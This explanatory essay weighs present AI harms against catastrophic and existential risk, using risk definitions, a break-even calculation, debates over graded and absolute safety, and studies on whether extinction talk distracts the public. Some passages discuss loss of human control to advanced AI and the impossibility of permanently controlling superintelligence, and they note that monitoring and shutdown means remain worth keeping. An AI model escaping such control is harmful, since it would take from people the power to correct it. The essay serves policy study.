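# How to weigh near-term against long-term risks in choosing AI safety measures

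## What are near-term and long-term AI risks, and why compare them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does harm. Criminals use it for fraud, biased software influences prison sentences, and chatbots sometimes give dangerous advice. Many researchers also fear that later systems could kill a large part of humanity or leave humans without control over their future. AI safety work tries to reduce both kinds of risk, but money, skilled people and political attention are scarce, so somebody has to decide how much goes to each. People who work on AI have argued over that decision for more than a decade, and it depends on ethics and decision theory as much as on computer science.

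Suppose a regulator has money for one more programme. It could pay inspectors to test the medical chatbots that the public already uses and take the dangerous ones off the market, or it could pay researchers to look for ways to keep much more capable future systems under human control. The inspectors will prevent a number of deaths that can be roughly estimated. The researchers may well prevent nothing, or they may help to prevent the death of everyone. Even if the regulator declines to say which matters more, its choice of programme implies a judgement.

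A government that funds programmes on both near-term and long-term AI risks must still decide which of them gets the next million. One reply is that nobody needs to choose, and *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) calls it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at the same time. That is plainly right about worry, but it doesn't remove the need to divide a budget.

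### Harm, risk and expected value

Harm is the broadest term in this debate. The definition of a "serious incident" in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, is a fair guide to what it covers. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system leads to a death or serious damage to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Many of these harms are not deaths, so a comparison based only on death tolls is incomplete.

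A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an event is. If a machine part has failed 3 times in 1,000 trials, engineers can estimate its probability of failure from that record. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so any probability given for one is a judgement, which may be well or poorly informed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) lists five common technical meanings of the word. Some people use it to mean only the probability of an unwanted event. In many technical fields, the standard meaning is probability multiplied by severity, with severity often measured in deaths. This usage entered risk analysis with an influential 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. The AI Act defines risk similarly but more loosely, as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, without specifying that the two be multiplied.

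The multiplication yields an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. An accident with a 10 per cent chance of killing 50 people has an expected toll of 5 deaths, the same as an accident that is certain to kill 5. Whether a decision maker ought to treat those two accidents alike is contested. The method also requires probabilities. Decision theorists call a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are available and "under uncertainty" when they are unavailable or only partly available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, almost every real decision falls under uncertainty, and treating one as a case of known probabilities is a simplification. This simplification is often useful, and it is harmless for a coin toss, but it may lead to serious errors when the possible outcome is the end of the world.

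Two further terms concern the size of the harm. A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of very many deaths or the breakdown of a society. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, a definition that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) classes a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover, though it adds that neither is acceptable. Extinction counts as an existential catastrophe only if it comes early. Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out at some point anyway, if only because the universe will run down.

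### Four distinctions behind "near-term" and "long-term"

The usual labels for the two sides of the regulator's choice are "near-term" and "long-term", which sound like dates. In practice people use them for several things at once. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, separate four:

- capabilities: whether the concern is with current AI systems or with much more advanced ones;
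- impacts: whether the effects on society are immediate or come much further into the future;
- certainty: whether the effects are relatively certain and well understood, or uncertain and speculative;
- extremity: whether to look at effects of every size, or to give priority to those that may be particularly large.

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are each a spectrum. Only capabilities and impacts concern time. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's account, certainty and extremity are better understood as researchers' reasons for working on one problem over another. The four tend to go together, since anyone who looks for very large effects may have to accept speculative ones, but some examples show that they don't always. The placement of these examples on each spectrum is rough, and people who know the cases well would dispute some of them.

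| Case | AI system | When the harm comes | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial bias in software that rates criminal defendants | In use today | Now | Fairly high | Grave for those it affects, far short of a catastrophe |
| Inequality that today's algorithms make permanent | In use today | Over decades | Low | Large, perhaps irreversible |
| A pandemic from a weapon that a novice built with a chatbot's help | Today's, or the next few years' | Perhaps within three years | Low | Possibly millions of deaths |
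| Loss of human control to AI far more capable than people | Much more advanced | Disputed | Low | Up to extinction |

A pandemic caused with the help of AI is hard to classify as either a near-term or a long-term risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a review by over 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). According to AI Governance Tracker's summary of the report, several developers released models in 2025 although they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers tightened their safeguards as a precaution. It is hard to assess how far the difficulty of getting materials and equipment would still stop an attacker. The technology already exists and an attack could come soon, but the evidence is thin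 and the possible death toll is enormous. A funder whose policy is "near-term problems first" would therefore still have to decide whether this risk qualifies.

The impacts dimension is also ambiguous, because "near-term" and "long-term" can describe when an effect begins or how long it lasts. Extinction three years from now would begin very soon and be permanent. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers will neglect the lasting effects of present systems, such as injustices that become irreversible or a slow change in what people expect of privacy.

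The word "long-term" is outdated for another reason. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) proposes abandoning it because many leading experts think the decisive advance in AI may come this decade. If there is even a fair chance that they are right, a person who cares only about the next ten years has a reason to care about AI catastrophe.

Loose use of the labels "near-term" and "long-term" has confused at least one debate. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni used a survey of experts to argue that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, since few of them expected it soon. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied that Bostrom's case for worrying did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about how important the problem is and whether anyone can usefully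 work on it now.

Naming harms by their source and size is clearer. "Near-term harm" will mean harm from AI systems that exist now or will exist within a few years. "Catastrophic" and "existential" risk keep the meanings above, which don't depend on date. These terms overlap, and the pandemic falls under two of them. Most of the hard choices are between reducing fairly certain harm of limited scale and reducing the risk of a vast but uncertain disaster, whenever it might come.

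### A short history of the dispute

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) named the two sides "presentists," who think attention should go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists," who think it should go to AI that could one day transform the world. The futurists came first. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good warned of machines that would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. When the early predictions of human-level AI failed, most of the field turned to narrow, practical systems, and talking about thinking machines could then damage a researcher's reputation.

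Two developments around 2014 brought the sides into open conflict. AI systems began to work much better, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made a sober philosophical case for the old worry. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that fear of an existential threat was a distraction from the sexism and racism that engineers were building into software. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Crawford was objecting that the other side neglected victims, whereas Ng thought nobody could do useful work on so remote a problem.

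Baum also noted that people on both sides can care about others and share the principle that every life counts equally, yet disagree about how far it extends. Racial bias is wrong because it violates this principle. But if the principle extends to everyone who might live in the future, a present case of racial bias can look small next to a threat to all those later lives.

In an early attempt to reconcile near-term and long-term concerns, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the divide between them a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They argued that policies and collaborations set up for today's problems could shape how later ones turn out, and that people working on today's problems could use the forecasting done by those focused on the long term.

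The dispute became public in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with thousands of signatures, asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied within days, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, that the harms of AI are "real and present" and that the letter addressed none of them. The letter had in fact addressed some of them. It asked whether machines should be allowed to flood information channels with propaganda, and it called for legal liability for harm and for watermarks on synthetic media. Gebru and colleagues also supported watermarks. The letter did leave out the exploitation of workers and the taking of artists' and writers' work as training data.

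In May 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter, of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to turn from science fiction to the problems of today. Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The press release also called it crucial to address the harm that people already suffer, and Brauner and Chan (2023) defended a similar middle position that August in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Häggström quotes Hinton as judging the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than discrimination, though Hinton granted that discrimination needs urgent action. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability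 for AI*, still wanted to move attention away from what their title calls "longtermist abstractions".

These exchanges went nowhere partly because the two sides were often answering different questions. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) distinguishes the evaluation of particular risks from the politics of risk. Corporate risk managers evaluate hazards by charting their likelihood and impact. Sætra and Danaher's tentative chart puts human extinction through runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. A company can then treat a hazard, tolerate it, pass it to someone else or give up the activity that causes it. The politics of risk concerns who gains when everyone talks about a certain danger. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson was making a claim about motives when she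 called the extinction statement an attempt to interfere with regulation, so no estimate of the probability of extinction could answer her.

The distinction is useful but limited. A warning can serve the interests of the people who give it and still be true, so a regulator who distrusts the companies' motives still needs to judge how likely the disaster is. Yet some critics hold that the chart is political, because whoever draws it chooses which harms to list and what to count as impact. Sætra and Danaher doubt that the fiercest critics would ever fill one in. In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) try to get around the problem by looking for policies that both camps can support for different reasons.

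### Two measures at the same price

Suppose measure A, such as inspecting medical chatbots, is certain to save 10,000 lives over ten years. Measure B, such as research on controlling advanced AI, costs the same and lowers the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive. How much must B lower that chance to do as much good as A?

If the only thing that counts is the expected number of lives saved, then B's value is the cut in the probability multiplied by 8 billion. The two measures are equal when

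cut in probability × 8,000,000,000 = 10,000

so that

cut in probability = 10,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000125

or 1.25 in a million. This is the break-even reduction. A bigger cut favours B and a smaller one favours A. With a cut of 1 in 10,000, B saves 800,000 lives in expectation, eighty times as many as A. With a cut of 1 in 10 million it saves 800, and A is clearly better.

The figure is a difference between two probabilities, which is easy to confuse with the size of the danger. If the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, B has to bring it down to 0.999875 per cent, which removes one part in 8,000 of the danger. If the chance is only 1 in 10,000, B has to remove one part in 80. If it is below 1.25 in a million, B is the worse choice even if it removes the danger completely. Price and Connelly state a related rule of thumb that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must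 be before anyone can safely ignore it. The arithmetic supports this rule on the condition that someone knows how to reduce the risk, because otherwise B has no value.

The number of people at stake matters just as much. For a catastrophe that would kill 80 million people, or 1% of the world's population, the break-even reduction in risk is 1.25 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than for one that would kill everyone.

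A threshold of 1.25 in a million will seem very low to many people, which gives the argument its force but is also a reason to be suspicious of it. At exactly the break-even point, A saves 10,000 people every time, while B makes no difference in 799,999 cases out of 800,000. Nobody can measure so small a change in the probability of a unique event, so any claim about whether B meets the threshold must rest on argument.

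The calculation also makes several assumptions. It counts only deaths and gives no weight to people not yet born. It treats the probabilities as known, and it treats a small chance of saving billions as no worse than a certainty of saving thousands. It assumes that people whom AI is harming now have no special claim to help, and that neither measure affects the risk the other is meant to reduce. The following sections change one assumption at a time.

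## Is safety a matter of degree?

The break-even calculation assumes that a regulator can count a fall in the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.999875 per cent as progress and weigh it against 10,000 saved lives. Some people would reject that at once, because they think a world with a 0.999875 per cent chance of extinction is still unsafe and measure B has therefore achieved nothing. The dispute is partly about what "safe" means and partly about how much anyone may demand of an AI system.

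In 2006 the philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson distinguished two concepts of safety. Something is absolutely safe only if it carries no risk of the harm in question, and relatively safe if that risk is low enough. A car model that rarely crashes and protects its passengers well when it does can reasonably be called relatively safe, but it is not absolutely safe, because any driver may crash. Hardly anything is absolutely safe, since even staying at home carries some risk of a fall. Some writers on aviation use the absolute concept and define safety as the absence of accidents, while the US Supreme Court has treated "safe" as compatible with some risk.

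Relative safety presupposes graded safety, the view that one system or policy can be safer than another even if neither is safe without qualification. Judging a risk "low enough" requires being able to rank risks as lower or higher.

Ordinary English seems to fit the graded view. In *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2016) examined how people use words such as "safe", "secure" and "risky". Their data came from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, according to the doctoral thesis *Risk, language and discourse*. They found that all three adjectives often appear in comparisons, which they take as evidence against all-or-nothing readings. They also found that people rarely use "risk" numerically, so someone who calls one street safer than another need not be thinking of a probability.

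This evidence is weaker than it looks. One theatre can be emptier than another even though a theatre is only empty if nobody is in it. Similarly, people could rank things as more or less safe and still call only risk-free things "safe". How people talk about the safety of streets and cars also doesn't settle what to demand of a technology that might kill everyone.

### What makes one thing safer than another

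Safety has two obvious dimensions, the severity of a harm and its probability, and both are hard to measure. A death is worse than a broken leg, but nobody can say how many broken legs are as bad as a death. Risk analysts often avoid the problem by counting only deaths, assuming that lesser harms rise and fall with them. That assumption may be reasonable for road traffic, but not for software that rates criminal defendants.

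Multiplying probability by severity doesn't always identify the safer option either. For example, one medicine might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people, and another an even chance of killing 30, with no deaths otherwise. The expected tolls are 10 and 15 deaths, so the first medicine is safer by that measure. Many people would call the second safer, because it can never kill more than 30. Over enough separate choices like this, the average toll would come close to the expected one, but the toll from a single choice could be far from it.

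Another dimension of safety is epistemic uncertainty, or doubt about how good one's own knowledge is. Suppose a traveller must choose between two bridges. Villagers say that bridges like the first collapse less than once in 10,000 crossings. A team of scientists has carefully inspected the second and puts its chance of collapse at 1 in 5,000. The scientists' figure is worse, but a cautious traveller might well prefer their bridge because the villagers' figure could be badly wrong. *Safety and decision-making* (2006), a philosophy thesis, concludes from common engineering practice that making something safer must include reducing uncertainty as well as risk. Not everyone agrees. Engineers who add a barrier they expect never to need may simply remember that people make mistakes and that improbable things happen, and neither thought requires making uncertainty part of the concept of safety.

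The dispute matters when comparing AI systems. A medical chatbot that has answered millions of questions under observation may have an error rate that is uncomfortably high but well known. A new and much more capable system may have a lower estimated error rate, but based on far less evidence. Ranking the two by these estimates alone ignores the difference in evidence.

Control is a more doubtful candidate, because more human control can make an accident either more or less likely. An aircraft whose pilots cannot switch off the autopilot sounds dangerous, but a nuclear plant that depends on constant decisions by badly trained staff is less safe than one that runs almost automatically. Even excellent staff can't react as fast as a machine. With very advanced AI, control also matters in another way. If people permanently lost the power to decide their own future, many would count that loss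 as a harm in itself, even if nobody died.

Safety has several dimensions, so two systems can't always be ranked by how safe they are. One may be less likely to fail, while the other would do less harm if it failed. Safety can still be a matter of degree, because that only requires some comparisons to be clear, and many are. For example, if a developer repairs a fault and changes nothing else, the system is safer than it was.

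### Where "safe" begins

A regulator that must approve or reject a product needs a threshold as well as a scale. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The international standard on safety, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines safety in nearly the same way, as freedom from risk that is not tolerable (reported in *The Conscience Fallacy*, 2026).

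Definitions like Habli's use a threshold to divide a continuous scale into safe and unsafe. Suppose a health authority accepts at most one dangerous answer in 100,000 from a medical chatbot. A chatbot that gives one in 90,000 fails and one that gives one in 110,000 passes, although they are almost equally safe. A chatbot that gives one in 10 million also passes, and is about ninety times safer than the one that barely passed.

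Habli says that anyone who sets the threshold must ask to whom the risk is acceptable, and given what other considerations. Habli treats acceptability as a social matter, so the people who bear the risk, or representatives they trust, should take part in the decision. Companies often fall short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's references to an "acceptable" level of risk as vague and discretionary, and *The Conscience Fallacy* points out that Meta's framework leaves Meta to judge what is acceptable.

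The phrase "given what else" creates a problem for the definition. People who fled slavery in the American South risked severe punishment and sometimes death. Their escape was not safe, but the risk was worth taking because of what they were leaving. If "safe" means "acceptably risky", then their escape was safe, which sounds wrong. An AI company could exploit the same confusion. Suppose its system is twice as profitable, or twice as useful to medicine, as everyone expected. That may make a given chance of disaster more acceptable, but it doesn't make the system any safer. It is clearer to determine how large the risk is first, and then ask separately whether the benefits justify it. A small risk isn't automatically acceptable, because it adds to the risks people already bear.

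### The case for all or nothing

The best argument for absolute safety is that some failures can't be undone. When hackers break into a bank, the bank can restore its records, compensate its customers and repair the flaw. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, argue that a single failure of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, could cause a catastrophe with no chance of recovery. Cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, but they say AI safety has to prevent all of them. They think this is impossible, because every security system eventually fails.

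They support this with a list of AI failures since 1959, including a false alarm of nuclear attack in 1983 and a fatal crash of a self-driving car in 2016. The list shows that AI systems fail in many ways, but it gives no failure rate because it leaves out the occasions on which such systems worked. Humanity also survived every failure on the list and could learn from it.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has since made a stronger version of the argument, which *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out premise by premise. Yampolskiy argues that controlling superintelligence forever would take a "perpetual safety machine", which he compares to a perpetual motion machine. Developers would have to write the most complex software in history without a bug and keep it bug-free for a century or more, while the system kept modifying itself. Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check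 software, can approach certainty about such a system but never reach it, and with an existential risk there would be no second chance.

These premises make a good case that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, but they don't show that disaster is probable. Most software bugs kill no one, and imperfect software helps land aircraft every day. The comparison with perpetual motion also assumes too much. The laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion, but Yampolskiy cites no comparable law that rules out a very low risk from AI.

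Irreversible harm justifies a stricter standard, but safety is still a matter of degree, because even a binary outcome can be more or less probable. A player of Russian roulette ends each round either alive or dead, yet someone forced to play would still prefer a revolver with a hundred chambers to one with six.

Even researchers who expect disaster by default often talk in probabilities. Some of them would call an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human abilities or better across most kinds of task) "safe" if deploying it carried no more than a 50 per cent chance of killing over a billion people. They set the bar this low because they think present methods would make everyone's death almost certain. They also expect that anyone who could reduce the risk below 50 per cent for a system powerful enough to matter could then reduce it much further without great difficulty.

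That expectation suggests a more defensible version of the all-or-nothing view, which is a claim about engineering. The chance of disaster from a superintelligent system may be close to either 1 or 0, depending on whether its makers have solved the central problem of controlling it, with few real designs in between. If so, small improvements to a hopeless design are worth very little.

Measure B could still be worth its price. Take a 1 per cent chance of extinction, and suppose that B has a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a complete solution that everyone then adopts, and otherwise achieves nothing. It lowers the chance of extinction by

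0.01 × 1/8,000 = 0.00000125

which is exactly the break-even reduction. In terms of expected lives, a small chance of removing the danger does as much good as certainly removing a small part of it. So the regulator can accept the all-or-nothing claim about engineering and still make graded comparisons between programmes.

### How small risks add up

The phrase "mostly safe" can hide a serious danger when people use a system many times. Suppose that a system has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing disastrously on each use, and that the uses are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the next. The system gets through one use with probability 0.999, through two with probability 0.999 × 0.999, and through a thousand with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. Therefore

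chance of at least one failure = 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. Over 10,000 uses the figure exceeds 99.99 per cent. A developer who wanted to hold the total for 1,000 uses down to 1 per cent would have to reduce the chance per use to about 1 in 100,000.

For a medical chatbot, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means about one dangerous answer in every thousand. Inspectors can find the fault and the developer can correct it. If a failure kills everyone, no one is left to correct it. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker are right about this contrast, but it is compatible with treating safety as a matter of degree. The regulator has to grade the risk over the whole period in which people will use the system, because the chance of failure in a single use understates it.

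The same mathematics shows that their claim of inevitable failure goes too far. Failure is certain in the long run only if the yearly risk doesn't shrink fast enough. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century and approaches certainty after that. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total over all future time is only about 2 per cent. Whether people could make the risk from advanced AI shrink like that is an open question that can't be settled by the definition of safety.

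Independence is also a strong assumption, because copies of one AI model share the same flaws. In an extreme case, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the model contains a flaw that would cause disaster on first use, and otherwise it never fails. The chance of disaster over 1,000 uses is then still 0.1 per cent. Real systems probably lie between this case and full independence, so the 63 per cent figure illustrates how risk can build up with repeated use but isn't a forecast for any actual system.

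### When is a system "safe enough"?

If the regulator accepts that safety is a matter of degree, it still has to decide how much is enough, and "safe enough" is vague. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) examines a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare photographs of members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched several members, 40 per cent of whom were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that Rekognition was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set too low a confidence threshold, the minimum confidence score at which the software reports a match.

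According to Dobbe and colleagues, Amazon judged the service by the purposes it had agreed with private customers, while the ACLU asked whether the service protected vulnerable people from a mistaken match. Both sides valued protection, but they had different people and situations in mind, so better measurement alone would not have ended the argument.

Philosophers disagree about the nature of this vagueness. Some hold that the options have an exact ranking, even if nobody knows it. Others hold that the relation between the values is itself fuzzy, or that values such as liberty and equality cannot be compared at all. Dobbe and colleagues prefer the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not exactly equal, but people can still choose between them for reasons. On this view, a numerical threshold alone cannot settle a hard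 choice. Dobbe and colleagues want affected people to be able to object while developers design, train and deploy a system, and want developers to keep open the option of not building it.

That argument is persuasive about which harms should count and whom a system should protect, but less so as an objection to thresholds. Driving at 51 kilometres an hour is barely more dangerous than driving at 50, yet a town needs a speed limit, and a somewhat arbitrary one is better than none. A threshold for AI can be just as useful, as long as nobody assumes that danger begins exactly there.

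Developers can avoid part of the problem by comparing a new system with what it replaces. They may do this in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the comparison is attractive for AI. Aircraft engineers can test an aircraft against a precise specification, but AI developers discover many of a system's abilities only after training it, and often have no agreed set of right answers to test it against. They can still argue that the system is no worse than the people or software that did the job before.

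Saying that a new system is "no worse than before" treats safety as a matter of degree, and it doesn't require an exact figure for either system's risk. But the comparison's value depends on how safe the old system was, and Lee and colleagues note that the older process often never went through any formal certification. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice as often as an overworked telephone service does may still be quite dangerous. Repeated comparisons can also miss a gradual rise in risk. If each new version may be up to 10 per cent riskier than the one before it, the tenth successor may be 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times as risky as the original, even though every version passed its test. Comparing every version with one fixed baseline prevents this.

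It also helps to choose the standard before seeing the results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence of risk management, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses any particular danger. The paper adds that emerging safety practices for the most advanced AI often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it. Comparing a new AI with earlier ones helps least with the systems that worry people most, because no earlier system is a fair baseline for an AI far more capable than any before it.

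### Lifeboats for an unsinkable ship

Any threshold expressed as a probability depends on a calculation that may be wrong. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, gives the example of the Titanic, whose hull had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. People believed that the ship could not sink, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board when it sank, killing some 1,500 people.

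Hansson then imagines that a shipbuilder today designs a ship that really does seem unsinkable. The risk analysis gives an extremely low probability of sinking. Lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save, and the same money could save far more people elsewhere. These figures imply that the ship should have no lifeboats. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because if the figures are wrong, the result may be disastrous.

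Suppose, for example, that the analysis puts the chance of sinking at 1 in a billion but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the true chance of sinking is 1 in 100. The possibility of a mistake contributes a risk of 0.0001 × 0.01, or 1 in a million. That is a thousand times the calculated risk, so almost all the danger comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Including it lowers the cost of the lifeboats from $1 billion per life saved to about $1 million.

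A defender of calculation could reply that this example only shows how to calculate better. Hansson doubts that anyone can do so reliably, because it is hard to see how a calculation could allow for the chance that it is wrong. Engineers have other ways to cope with error. They might build a bridge to carry twice the greatest load they expect, partly in case their own theory is wrong. Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock, so that if one barrier fails for an unforeseen reason, the others may still hold.

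An AI developer's calculation that a new system will almost certainly stay under control is therefore a poor reason to stop monitoring it or to remove the means of shutting it down. But the same argument could justify a second set of lifeboats, and then a third, so at some point the cost has to count. The argument is most convincing for a safeguard that costs little compared with the possible disaster and doesn't share the weaknesses of the other safeguards. It also applies to measure B, since an estimate that B exceeds the break-even reduction may be as mistaken as an estimate that it falls short.

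### What turns on the answer

If safety is a matter of degree, the regulator may trade one risk against another. If B's cut in the chance of extinction is well below break-even, such as 1 in 10 million, the regulator can choose A. A regulator that puts absolute safety from extinction before everything else has to choose B, even if the cut is 1 in a trillion. Since the risk will probably never reach zero, that regulator would choose B every year and never provide inspectors for the medical chatbots.

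A similar result can come from the standard definition of risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that if a system has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity in a risk assessment appears to be infinite. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so a 1 per cent chance of extinction and a 1 in a billion chance would count as equally bad, and the calculation would give no reason to reduce one to the other. The paper responds with the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". "Reasonably" implies that some reductions are not worth their cost, so the principle works only if the loss is treated as finite. The paper's running example does this by counting 8 billion deaths.

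The other absolute option is to forbid the system. This is a serious proposal for superintelligence, but a ban would lower the chance of catastrophe without eliminating it, because a government or company might break it in secret. Its supporters therefore have to argue that a ban would make the world safer than the alternatives would, which is a claim about degree. The absolute standard would also take every medical chatbot off the market, including any that prevented more deaths than they caused.

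Treating safety as a matter of degree is compatible with setting a firm limit. A regulator could reject any system with more than a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction over its whole period of use, whatever its benefits, and weigh risks against benefits only for systems below that limit.

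## Does concern about future catastrophe take attention and money from present harms?

The regulator in the running example can pay for measure A or measure B but not both. Many critics think society as a whole faces a similar trade-off, and that the attention and money now going to a possible catastrophe would otherwise have gone to people whom AI is already harming. If so, worry about extinction leads to deaths today, even before anyone compares particular measures.

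Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a mild version of the claim in a November 2026 interview with Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. He agreed that people should worry about an apocalypse, but feared that they would end up unable to talk about anything else. The neglected subjects included how to encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them.

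Loi and colleagues, writing for the organisation AlgorithmWatch, make the stronger charge that concern about the far future attracts "outsized resources" partly because it suits technology companies, which can pay for research on superintelligence without changing anything they sell today. They accept that work on near-term risks and work on long-term risks could in theory help each other. But they think a method of calculation prevents this, because multiplying even a 1 per cent risk by all future generations makes it outweigh any present harm.

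Ethics and decision theory can address whether that method is sound, but whether anyone has lost money or attention because of it is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between resources. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) saw little competition for funding or researchers but thought that press coverage was a real problem. Krakovna wanted more work on advanced AI but would have been happy for journalists to drop the subject of superintelligence altogether, because the articles about it were so alarmist. Researchers have since gathered evidence on public concern, research and lawmakers.

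### Public concern

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about existential threats from AI. Others read about its present dangers or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

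For the most part, people who had just read stories about extinction did not rate present harms as less serious than the control group did, which is evidence against the idea that such stories distract readers from those harms. The stories raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause present harm, by 0.18 points in the first study and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. Participants consistently thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

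One result does suggest a distraction effect. In the second study, the extinction stories lowered ratings of how significant present harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many would probably produce some striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, the result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). In the larger third study, the stories raised the ratings by 0.11 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A small distraction effect on this measure is therefore still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

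These experiments cannot show how institutions behave. Participants can rate every danger as highly as they like, but editors have limited space and ministers have limited parliamentary time. If a newspaper prints a story about extinction instead of one about biased software, its readers may never hear about the software. Years of coverage may also affect people differently from five headlines in a survey. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes made a more cautious claim than the study's title, saying only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

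Talk of extinction may be a poor way to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot relate human extinction to their own lives. If they are right, even campaigners who care only about catastrophe have a reason to talk about present harms.

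### Researchers and money

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who works with whom in the two fields. They use "safety" for research on topics such as robustness, the control of advanced systems and existential risk, and "ethics" for research on fairness, accountability and present social harm. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 terms typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both.

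Such similar totals are hard to reconcile with the idea that research on catastrophe has driven ethics out of academic computer science. But they don't show what the safety researchers would have worked on otherwise. They also depend on which sources Roytburg and Miller used. Two of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics and fairness, and the study leaves out company reports and preprints, where a good deal of safety research appears. A paper on making today's chatbots more robust could also count as safety research, even if its authors have no interest in extinction.

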